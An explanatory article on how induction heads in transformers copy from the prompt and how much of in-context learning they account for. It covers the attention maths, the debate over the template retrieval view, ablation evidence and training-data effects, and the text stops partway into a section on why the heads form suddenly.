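# Induction heads and in-context learning algorithms as general-purpose computation

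## In-context learning and the template retrieval view

In-context learning is a change in a language model's predictions caused by the prompt, while the model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay fixed. For example, a user can type a few English words with their French translations, add one more English word, and get its translation from a model not trained specifically to translate. Researchers noticed the ability in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and it became widely known with GPT-3 a year later.

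Later research traced part of in-context learning to induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Researchers also showed that small transformers, networks of the type behind most current language models, can carry out learning algorithms such as gradient descent on examples in the prompt. Both findings bear on an older dispute over the template retrieval view, which holds that a language model answers by fetching and adapting patterns stored in training. A mechanism that works on any content looks like a counterexample to this view, but whether it is one depends on what counts as a stored pattern.

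### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands. An embedding matrix gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The residual stream at the token's position starts as this vector, and every later component reads from the stream and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it. Whatever one layer adds remains there for later layers unless some component subtracts it.

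Attention heads move information between positions. Each head has four trained matrices, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write as $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. At position $i$ the head multiplies the residual vector $x_i$ by $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the vector $x_j$ at each position up to and including $i$ by $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of query and key measures how well they match, and a softmax turns the matches into positive shares that add up to one:

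$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query vector. The head then takes a value, $x_j W_V$, from each position, adds the values up in proportion to their shares, and uses $W_O$ to write the result into the residual stream at position $i$:

$$\mathrm{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable, so a head can select a position by one property and copy a different property from it.

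The MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron; also called feed-forward layers) work on one position at a time. Each neuron $u$ in such a layer compares the residual vector $x$ with a trained vector $k_u$, passes the result through a nonlinear function $g$, and adds another trained vector $v_u$ in proportion:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot k_u)\, v_u$$

A well-known reading, which Ferrando and colleagues credit to Geva and colleagues (2021), treats the MLP layer as a key-value memory, in which $k_u$ detects a pattern and $v_u$ is the content retrieved when that pattern appears. The keys and values of an MLP layer are weights, while an attention head computes its keys and values from the prompt. A transformer therefore has two kinds of lookup, one into information stored during training and one into the prompt.

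After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The shortest path through the network skips every layer and goes straight from embedding to unembedding. Elhage and colleagues point out that this path can express only which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Such facts are stored in the weights before the model receives any prompt.

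Training sets all of these matrices, and they stay fixed while the model reads a prompt. Only the residual vectors, and therefore the shares $a_{ij}$, change between prompts, so the same matrices can route information along different paths. None of these changes carry over to a new, separate prompt. Some writers prefer to call in-context learning "metalearning". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, note that this name implies that the model learns a new ability, when it may only be locating one it already has, and they call the implication controversial. Much of the debate over template retrieval is about which of these the model does.

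### Few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference

Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways, and a result for one measure may not hold for the other. One is few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers a new item correctly after a few worked examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) gave their models ten input-output pairs followed by an eleventh input, and counted correct outputs over 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks.

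Token-loss difference measures in-context learning on ordinary text, without requiring any tasks. It is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. The loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next, and on average it falls as the model has more context. Olsson and colleagues found a difference of roughly 0.4 nats (units of the natural logarithm) in nearly every trained model they examined that had more than one layer, up to 13 billion parameters. This means that the probability of the correct token is, as a geometric average, about one and a half times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

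That near-constancy is odd, given that large models are much better than small ones at learning tasks from a prompt. Part of the explanation is that the measure is a difference, so any advantage a large model already has at token 50 cancels out. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text. Ten pairs of single words may take up no more than forty or fifty tokens, so a model could learn a task completely within the stretch that the measure discards.

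The averaging also matters, because an ability to infer a task from labelled pairs would barely change the average over running text. Many of the tokens that context makes easier to predict there are repeats, such as a surname that has already appeared. Few-shot accuracy does not distinguish between what the model learned from the prompt and what was already in its weights. In the translation example, the prompt shows that the task is to translate into French, but the French word itself has to come from training.

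Yin and Steinhardt demonstrated the disagreement by ablation in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Ablation is removing a component, or replacing its output with an average, to see what the model loses. Ablating function-vector heads, attention heads whose output encodes which task the prompt's examples show, reduced few-shot accuracy substantially. In models above a billion parameters, ablating only the induction heads that were not also function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. But in all but the small models, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for token-loss difference, though the gap narrowed with model size. A claim that some component "drives in-context learning" should therefore specify the measure used.

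### Approximate retrieval and vector programs

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, wrote one of the best-known statements of the template retrieval view. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts each token from the n−1 tokens before it, and he estimates that GPT-3.5 is roughly a 3,001-gram model. He describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval" because they rebuild a likely completion word by word, whereas a database returns its records exactly. He argues that this lets a model compose text that nobody has written before, but also means that it cannot guarantee to reproduce even what it has seen.

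Calling a system an n-gram model doesn't specify how it computes its predictions. In this sense, any system that maps a window of earlier tokens to probabilities for the next one is an n-gram model. No model could store a table of all 3,000-token contexts, so some computation has to replace the table.

Kambhampati's empirical argument is more informative. He compares a language model's correct answer to a job candidate's correct explanation of why manhole covers are round. That explanation once revealed something about the candidate's reasoning, but now it mostly shows that the candidate has studied the question banks. To test whether a language model was reasoning or recalling, his group renamed the objects and actions in planning problems. This left the logic unchanged, but the wording no longer resembled anything the model could have stored. GPT-4 had solved about 30 per cent of problems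 in Blocks World, where the task is to restack blocks into a given arrangement, but its score collapsed after the renaming. Standard planning software still solved the renamed problems without difficulty.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, repeated the comparison on 600 problems with later models. Without a worked example, the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6 per cent in the familiar wording and 0.8 per cent in the disguised one. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that writes out many intermediate steps before answering, solved 97.8 per cent in the familiar wording, 52.8 per cent in the disguised one, and 37.3 per cent when the names were random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the older models as approximate retrievers and o1 as trained to be an approximate reasoner, so they do not extend the retrieval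 claim to every system built on a language model.

The collapse shows that wording matters a great deal to these models, but not that they have learned only particular wordings. A general procedure that runs somewhat less reliably on strange words would also produce a steep fall, because the plans in this test run from 2 to 16 steps and errors compound. A model that got each step right four times in five would complete a ten-step plan only about one time in nine.

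François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, put forward a different version in his essay *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (October 2023). He begins with word2vec, a 2013 method that represented each word as a vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a result near "queen", so a single direction in the space worked as a small function from male nouns to their female counterparts. Chollet argues that a large language model also arranges tokens in a vector space, but that its many layers can hold functions far more complex than vector addition. He calls these functions "vector programs" and supposes that a model contains millions of them.

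In this view, a prompt is a database query with two parts. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite this in the style of" are the program key, which points to a location in the space of programs, while "Shakespeare" and the poem are the program inputs. The database is continuous, so a slightly different phrasing retrieves a slightly different program. Chollet therefore describes prompt engineering as a search for the phrasing that retrieves the best program. A query can also land between stored items and return something that nobody stored, which may be a sound generalisation or a hallucination.

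Chollet presents this view as one of several useful mental models and reports no experiment to support it. Its weakness is interpolation. If programs between the stored ones also count as retrieved, with no limit on how far they can be from the stored ones, almost any success can be made to fit the account afterwards.

### What a model might be retrieving

Kambhampati's and Chollet's accounts differ over what the model retrieves. In the strong form of the view, stored-content retrieval, the model retrieves particular texts, facts or word sequences. Completing "Barack" with "Obama" is a pure case. In the weaker form, stored-program retrieval, the model retrieves procedures, and the prompt supplies their inputs. Chollet's essay is mostly about programs, although he grants that a model also stores plenty of data. Kambhampati's renaming test is aimed at stored content, since changing names should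 do little harm to a procedure that accepts any name. But he uses "retrieval" more broadly than his test does. He says that fine-tuning (further training on planning problems with their solutions) only turns planning into memory-based retrieval, and in that sense a procedure that training has compiled into the weights might also count as retrieved.

Attention is designed to look up information within the prompt. The terms "query", "key" and "value" suggest a database, but the records are the tokens the user has supplied, which may never have appeared in that order during training. If this counted as template retrieval, so would any program that reads its own input. Training does supply the matrices that determine which positions match and what the head copies from them.

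*Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) reports that reasoning models of that year use deliberate reasoning and direct retrieval from internal memory together to produce final answers. It finds that reasoning is more dominant in larger models and in subjects such as mathematics and logic.

Prompts of made-up words or random tokens are one way to tell the forms apart. A model's vocabulary is fixed, so an invented word such as "blicketry" reaches it as a string of familiar tokens, and only their order can be new. The vocabulary of 65,536 tokens that Olsson and colleagues used allows about 280 trillion three-token sequences. Their small models trained on about 10 billion tokens of text, which can have contained at most one in 28,000 of those sequences. A sequence of fifty random tokens is practically certain to be new.

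Suppose a prompt contains such a run and then begins it again. Under stored-content retrieval, there is no reason to expect the model to continue the run correctly, since nothing in the training text matches. It should instead predict whatever usually follows the latest token or two. Under lookup within the prompt, the model should succeed, provided that some head can find the earlier occurrence and copy the token that followed it. Under stored-program retrieval, it should also succeed if "repeat the sequence" is among the programs. Olsson and colleagues use this set-up to identify induction heads because random tokens rule out the possibility that a head is relying on familiar phrases.

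Suppose the prompt shows pairs of invented words, each followed by the same two words in reverse order, and ends with a new pair. Stored content is again no use. Lookup can supply the two words but not, by itself, the rule for arranging them. A stored program for swapping two items would be enough to complete the task. If the model retrieves stored programs, it should succeed unless the rule itself is unlike anything in training, in which case it should fail or apply the nearest rule it has. A test that uses invented words but a familiar rule therefore can't reveal that failure.

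Induction heads and circuits that run gradient descent on the examples in a prompt are content-independent mechanisms, meaning that they apply the same rule to any tokens or values. When such a mechanism produces an answer, the answer did not come from a stored text. But the model acquired the mechanism in training, and someone who holds Chollet's version of the template retrieval view can reply that a rule that accepts any input is exactly what a stored program is. It therefore remains open whether content-independent mechanisms count against template retrieval at all, and if they do, whether they count only against stored content or also against stored programs.

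## How an induction head copies from the prompt

An induction head forms a two-head circuit with a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each position the token that came just before it. The induction head compares the current token with these records, attends to the position whose record matches, and raises the probability of the token there. Elhage and colleagues discovered this circuit in transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers, which were simple enough for them to trace the computation through the weights.

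### The two heads at work

In the prompt "blick fep dax blick", assume each made-up word is a single token. A real tokenizer would split the words, and the circuit would copy them piece by piece. The previous-token head acts first. At each position, it attends to the position before, whatever tokens are present, and copies the token there into the current position's residual stream. Position 2 now holds "fep" and a record that "blick" came before it. Position 3 holds "dax" and a record of "fep", and position 4 holds "blick" and a record of "dax".

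In the next layer, the induction head computes its query at position 4 from the current token, "blick". It computes its keys from the records, so the key at each position represents the token before it. Elhage and colleagues call this shift the central trick. Position 1 doesn't match, even though "blick" is there, because its key doesn't depend on the token at its own position. Position 2 matches because its record is "blick". The head therefore attends to position 2, just after the earlier "blick", and reads "fep" there. It then writes a vector at position 4 that raises the score of "fep" as the next token.

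### The query-key and output-value matrices

A head's queries and keys affect its behaviour only through their dot products, and its value and output matrices always act one after the other. Elhage and colleagues therefore merge the four matrices into two:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O$$

These are the query-key matrix and the output-value matrix. (Elhage and colleagues multiply in the opposite order, so their formulas look transposed.)

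Let $e(t)$ be the embedding of token $t$, and let $P$ be the output-value matrix of the previous-token head. Leaving position information aside, the residual stream at position $j$ after the first layer is

$$x_j = e(t_j) + e(t_{j-1})\,P$$

The induction head scores position $j$ from position $i$ as $x_i W_{QK} x_j^{\top}$, with the constant $\sqrt{d_h}$ absorbed into the matrix. Each $x$ is a sum of two parts, so the score expands into four terms. The term that makes the head an induction head is

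$$e(t_i)\; W_{QK} P^{\top}\; e(t_{j-1})^{\top}$$

This term compares the current token with the token before position $j$. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head's output feeds into another head's keys. The other three terms either compare the current token with the token at $j$ or involve the token before the current one, and a minimal induction head hardly needs them.

The comparison works if $W_{QK}P^{\top}$ is close to $\lambda I$, a multiple of the identity matrix. The term is then approximately $\lambda\, e(t_i)\cdot e(t_{j-1})$. If the embeddings have length one and are nearly orthogonal, this is $\lambda$ when the two tokens are the same and close to zero otherwise. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, looked for this structure in a two-layer model with one head per layer, trained to copy repeated segments. Their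 measure of how far the diagonal entries of $W_{QK}P^{\top}$ stood out from the rest jumped when the model began to copy correctly on unfamiliar data.

The matrix $P$ must also keep the record separate from the position's own token so that the induction head can distinguish "this is blick" from "this follows blick". Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied similar two-layer models and described his results in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. In his models, the previous-token head copied the token into a separate subspace of the residual stream, and the induction head's query-key matrix translated it back.

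On the output side, the head adds the following to the scores for the next token, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\; e(t_j)\, W_{OV} W_U$$

The head copies if $e(t)\,W_{OV}W_U$ is largest at the entry for $t$ itself, for every token $t$.

### Attention in the worked example

Suppose a match scores 3 and every other position scores 0. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score, which gives 20.1 for "fep" and 1 for each of the other three positions. "Fep" receives 20.1/23.1 = 0.87 of the attention. If the match scores 8 instead, "fep" receives 0.999.

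| Position | Token | Record of the token before | Share if a match scores 3 | Share if a match scores 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blick | none | 0.043 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | fep | blick | 0.870 | 0.999 |
| 3 | dax | fep | 0.043 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | blick | dax | 0.043 | 0.0003 |

Suppose also that full attention to a token would add 5 to that token's score as the next token. With a match score of 3, the head adds 4.35 to "fep" and 0.22 to "dax", which multiplies the odds of "fep" against "dax" by about 62. Whether "fep" becomes the most likely token still depends on what the rest of the model adds to the scores.

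A match score that is high enough for four positions can be much too low for a long prompt. If only one of 1,000 positions matches, a score of 3 gives "fep" only 2 per cent of the attention, and a score of 8 gives it 75 per cent. The match score has to grow with the logarithm of the prompt's length to keep this share constant.

The softmax shares always add up to one, even if nothing matches. With four equal scores, the head would attend to each position equally and promote a blend of everything in the prompt. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, the head instead attends to the start-of-text token when there is no match. The value vector at that position is small, so the head adds almost nothing.

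### How well the description fits trained models

Elhage and colleagues checked the weights of their two-layer model by computing eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or flips, and a positive eigenvalue means it doesn't flip. Matrices that match or copy tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues, since they map each token back towards itself. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. The researchers had picked these heads because they composed strongly with the previous-token head, but strong composition could just as well have come with negative eigenvalues. They also warn that the test is only a summary, since a matrix can have all positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

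In a more direct test, Scherlis replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating the head this avoided. Exact attention to the previous token avoided 99 per cent of the increase for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches of the current token avoided about 65 per cent, so this simple account leaves out about a third of what the head contributes. Adding matches on the last two tokens, so that "blick fep dax … blick fep" leads to "dax", avoided another 10 per cent.

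A correction to Elhage and colleagues' paper also supports this. The original diagram showed the induction heads composing with a single first-layer head because a software bug had hidden other connections. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Why one attention layer is not enough

In a single layer, the attention score between two positions depends only on the two tokens and their positions. An induction head needs a score that also depends on the token before the one it attends to, but there is no earlier layer to write that information into the key.

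The prompt "blick fep dax wug blick" should continue with "fep", and "dax fep blick wug blick" should continue with "wug". In both prompts, "fep" is at position 2, "wug" is at position 4 and the query comes from "blick" at position 5. A one-layer head therefore gives "fep" the same score in both prompts, and likewise "wug", so it can't favour "fep" in one and "wug" in the other. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by mixing each key with the key of the position before it, and one-layer models then acquired the in-context learning they had lacked.

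Ordinary one-layer models copy more crudely. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models attended to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raised the probability of those tokens. Such a head stores the link between an earlier token and the current one separately from the link between the earlier token and the predicted one. As a result, a head that promotes "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also promote "bay" after "keep … in".

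The two-prompt argument covers only one head, and a model might combine many heads in some less obvious way. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a limit for the whole layer. The task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision solves this task for inputs of length $n$, $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$.

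The proof uses the transformer to send information between two people, Alice and Bob. Alice holds $k$ bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. They build a sequence from her bits, with a question mark before the bit Bob wants and a zero before each of the others. The sequence ends with another question mark, where a transformer that solves the task must output the bit Bob wants. A head's output is a weighted average over positions, so Alice only needs to send Bob the weighted average and total weight of her positions. For all heads together, this takes $hmp$ bits, up to a constant factor. Bob combines these with his own positions to compute the answer. Since he could have asked for any of the $k$ bits, Alice's message must contain at least $k$ bits, and $k$ is about half the length of the sequence.

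Two layers solve the same task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of $n$, provided that the vocabulary is no larger than $n$. The gap is therefore exponential, but the theorem does not rule out that a one-layer model of ordinary size could solve the task by some other means. The standard small models of Elhage and colleagues, for example, had 12 heads, 768 dimensions and a context of 2,048 tokens. At 16 bits of precision, $hmp$ would be about 147,000, far above the theorem's minimum, which is at most about a thousand for this context length.

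Training experiments suggest that one-layer models don't easily learn to copy from the prompt. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) generated text from the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare, but changed what followed certain trigger letters. Within a sequence, each trigger was always followed by the same letter, which was chosen afresh for every sequence, so the model could learn the pairings only from the sequence itself. From the second occurrence of a trigger onwards, a two-layer model predicted the right letter more than 99 per cent of the time when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95 per cent of the time when they varied. A one-layer model did so about 55 per cent of the time.

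A single layer is also limited in how many lookups it can chain. In a two-hop task, the model finds the token that followed the last "blick" and then looks up what followed an earlier occurrence of that token. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that one attention-only layer with $k$ heads cannot perform $k+1$ hops, even on strings of $4k+3$ tokens. A layer with 12 heads, for example, cannot perform 13 hops, even on strings of 51 tokens.

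### Prefix-matching and copying scores

Large models with MLP layers are too complicated for the weight analysis described above, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the score of whichever token it attends to (copying).

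To measure prefix matching, they draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most common and the rarest, repeat the run four times and put a start-of-text token in front. The score is the average attention from each token to the positions just after its earlier occurrences. Song and colleagues write a similar score for a segment that appears twice:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t \in I} a_{t,\;t-L+1}$$

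Here $I$ is the set of positions in the second copy and $L$ is the distance between the copies. In the worked example, the second "blick" is at position 4 and $L$ is 3, so the relevant entry is the attention from position 4 to position 2, which is 0.87.

To compute the copying score, Olsson and colleagues pass the head's output directly through the unembedding and keep only the token scores that rise above the average. They then calculate the attended token's share of this rise among the tokens in the sample. The copying score ranges from −1, if the head raises only other tokens, to 1, if it raises only the attended token.

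The two scores can diverge. In a 13-billion-parameter model, a head that repeated text word for word scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. A head that took part in translation scored 0.85 for prefix matching but 0.20 for copying. The researchers guess that later layers have to process the translation head's output further, and the copying score does not measure such indirect effects.

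The test must use random tokens because the cruder copying heads would often pass on ordinary text. After "Mrs", a head that attends to any earlier surname, whether or not it followed "Mrs", will often pick the right one, but it would fail on random tokens.

More than one circuit can produce a high score. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a different circuit, one that works by pointer arithmetic. At position 4 in the example, a head in an earlier layer would find the first "blick" and copy its position, 1. The induction head would shift this to 2 and attend there. The earlier head's output now feeds into the induction head's query rather than its key. This circuit requires position information in the residual stream, which Elhage's and Olsson's own models did not add there. According to *Induction heads*, an illustrated online guide, the pointer-arithmetic circuit also seems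 to form less easily than the K-composition version.

### What is content-independent

Olsson and colleagues write that the rule "applies regardless of what A and B are", where A is the repeated token and B is the token that followed it earlier. They add in a note that some heads may specialise in certain kinds of A or B. This is consistent with their main claim, which is that induction heads largely decouple A from B. The head uses only A for matching and only B for copying, so its weights don't have to store the fact that B follows A.

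Bietti and colleagues wrote out weights that would do this. In the notation used above, their query-key matrix for the induction head is

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k \in Q} e(k)^{\top}\, e(k)\,P$$

where $Q$ is the set of tokens that can act as triggers. The sum has one term per token, and each term matches that token to the record of itself. A similar sum in the output matrix maps each token to its own entry in the unembedding. For a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, a table of every possible pair would need about 4.3 billion entries, while matching needs only one term per token. If the sum includes every token, it amounts to the general rule "match whatever is the same". A token missing from the sum would not trigger the head at all.

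In the trained models, the induction head responded only to the trigger letters if these were the same in every training sequence, and to any repeated letter if the triggers varied. The head trained on fixed triggers still copied whatever letter had followed them in the current sequence, so it was general in what it copied but not in what triggered the copying. How well the models copied different letters also depended on training. Models trained only on successors drawn from ordinary letter-pair frequencies were less accurate when tested on other successors, while models trained on uniformly random successors did well on both. The architecture allows a general copying rule, but the training data determine how much of the vocabulary it covers.

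The weights must also supply embeddings that the head can tell apart. Random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude. The heads that Elhage and colleagues describe often compare vectors of only 64 dimensions, so if these vectors were random, the dot product for two different tokens would typically be about 0.125 in magnitude. When a true match scores 8, a false one would then score around plus or minus 1, rather than the zero in the worked example. Trained embeddings also put related words close together, which makes inexact matches possible.

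Passing the random-token test is therefore evidence that a head can copy a pairing it has never encountered, as long as it has learned to recognise the tokens.

### Where the circuit errs

The rule works only when a token is followed by the same token as before. If "blick fep dax blick" continues with "wug", the head has wrongly promoted "fep", and the circuit has no way to detect the exception in advance. Olsson and colleagues found an example in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, where "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter". As induction heads formed during training, the model became worse at predicting "Potter" because it now gave "Dursley" a higher probability.

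The rest of the model can outweigh the induction head, because all components add to the same scores. In the model of Bietti and colleagues, a feed-forward layer stored which letters usually follow which, while the induction head supplied the letter from the current sequence. When triggers varied, the model often favoured the induction head's letter, but it tended to rely on the stored frequencies if that letter was already among the most likely by ordinary frequency. Copying is most useful for unusual successors, because a copied letter that would be rare in ordinary text is better evidence that the current sequence has a special pairing.

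## How induction heads form and how much in-context learning they carry

Elhage and colleagues found the induction circuit in two-layer models, which left open whether it matters in large ones. To find out, Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers, with one to forty layers, through training and ran more than 50,000 attention-head ablations. They proposed that induction heads, including ones that match similar rather than identical tokens, might account for most in-context learning in large language models.

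### The phase change

At each saved snapshot of a model, Olsson and colleagues scored every head for prefix matching and measured the token-loss difference. Both rose abruptly in the same window early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training. For the large models, this window came 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training. One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their token-loss difference stayed low.

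The researchers call this event a phase change because other measurements shifted with it. Before the window, predictions largely stopped improving after about the 50th token of a text. After the window, they kept improving well past that point. The training loss, which otherwise fell ever more slowly, also had a visible bump. The loss is averaged over a huge number of tokens, so an improvement in a rare skill such as arithmetic would barely show. The change must therefore have affected a large part of ordinary text.

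Induction heads and in-context learning may develop together because of a common cause. The researchers found no scheduled change in the training settings that would explain the timing of the phase change, although the learning rate warmup overlapped with it. In the small models, the warmup lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the phase change came at about 1 to 3 billion. The researchers trained each model only once and gave all models that shared a dataset the same text in the same order. A second set of small models, trained only on books, went through the same change.

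The timing is also less precise for the large models. The researchers saved snapshots of these models at intervals that doubled each time, so a window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens contains about one snapshot. That is enough to show that both measures rose early, but not how closely one followed the other.

### Smeared keys and ablations

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would form more easily. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

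$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the head's learned parameter, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is close to 0, the key at each position describes the previous token, so the head no longer needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

The change gave one-layer models the in-context learning they had lacked. It also made the rise in token-loss difference come sooner in deeper models, as expected if induction heads cause the rise. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment is weaker evidence about large models, which could have other mechanisms as well.

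The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from ablations, which removed attention heads one at a time from small models and remeasured in-context learning as the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In small models without MLP layers, induction heads accounted for almost all of this difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training. For small models with MLP layers, the researchers conclude that induction heads clearly contribute, but they treat the ablations as only suggestive that the heads contribute the majority.

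In the same ablations, removing most other heads increased the token-loss difference, which would normally indicate better in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can often predict a token from either general knowledge or the context, so a model that has lost some of its knowledge gains more from the context. Suppose a model has a loss of 4.0 nats at the 50th token and 3.6 at the 500th, and damage raises these to 4.6 and 4.0. The model is now worse at both positions, but its token-loss difference has grown from 0.4 to 0.6.

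They ran no ablations on their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. A larger model has more heads to remove and also costs more to run each time, so they estimate that the cost of a full set grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. A thousandfold increase in size therefore makes it about ten thousand times as expensive. Their own grading of the evidence reflects this gap:

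| Claim | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The case that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models therefore depends on extrapolating from small ones. Large and small models have similar curves, and Olsson and colleagues ask where the mechanism could have changed without affecting any of their measurements. The rival explanation they find most compelling is that large models have room for many other heads that build on earlier heads, and these might form in the same window of training. They consider their case stronger for the phase change than for the end of training, since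 the mechanism could change while the total amount of in-context learning stays at 0.4 nats.

### Repetition in the training data

The phase change shows when induction heads form, but not what in the training text leads them to form. Chan and colleagues found an early clue in 2022, when they trained transformers to classify images after seeing a few labelled examples. According to the summary in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), in-context learning became stronger when the data were bursty (similar items came in clusters), when the items within a class varied, and when class membership changed over time. The same properties weakened learning in the weights. This makes sense for changing classes, because a stored label soon goes out of date. Only a Zipfian distribution of labels, with a few very common ones and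 many rare ones, produced both kinds of learning at once.

Aoyama and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary text has a similar effect. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text, varied the training settings, and also examined existing models with up to 7 billion parameters. The size of the model made no significant difference to when induction heads appeared. The batch size $B$ (how many sequences the model reads per update) and the context size $C$ (how many tokens each sequence contains) did. The number of updates $U$ and the number of tokens $N$ before the heads begin to form were approximately

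$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad N = U B C = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}, \qquad T = e^{13.26}$$

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens, before induction heads form. Doubling the context size to 2,048 reduces the updates to about 1,800 but increases the tokens to about 60 million.

Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but part of this is automatic because both counts contain the factor $BC$. The formula also omits other settings that may matter. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about a million tokens per update, with a context length of 8,192. For these models, the formula predicts that induction heads start to form at roughly 0.4 billion tokens, well before the 1 to 3 billion they observed. That context is longer than any Aoyama and colleagues used in training, and the slow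 learning-rate warm-up may account for some of the delay.

Induction heads formed only when pairs of tokens repeated often enough in the training text. None appeared with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which leave little room for a pair to occur twice. In another set of runs, the researchers kept the other settings fixed and varied the share of passages that contained a repeated pair. Lowering the share did not significantly change when the heads started to form, but they developed more slowly and ended up weaker. When only 30 per cent of passages contained a repeated pair, no heads formed.

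They then separated two aspects of repetition. Frequency is how often an earlier word returns, as when "blick" reappears after "blick fep", and reliability is how often the same word follows it again, in this case "fep". They trained 60 models on artificial text that imitated the word-pair statistics of web text, each with a different combination of frequency and reliability. Reliability mattered more than twice as much. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not at a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, although 9 per cent of positions complete a repeated pair in both cases. A model therefore learns to copy from the prompt when copying has been reliable in its training text.

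A third experiment used fully synthetic text. Even when repeats were very common and reliable, no head scored highly for prefix matching unless each token also influenced which token came next in general. Other measures showed some induction-like behaviour in those models. Near the boundary where induction heads stop forming, they formed only in models trained on text with a Zipfian distribution and groups of similar words, which fits Chan and colleagues' finding about skewed data.

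### Why the change is sudden

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies how induction heads form in a model small enough for proofs. The input is a list of $N$ items, each followed by its label, and then a repeat of one item, whose label the model has to output. Items and labels are random vectors, drawn anew for every list, so the model cannot memorise the labels in its weights. The model has two attention layers with one head each, a final linear layer and no MLP layers.

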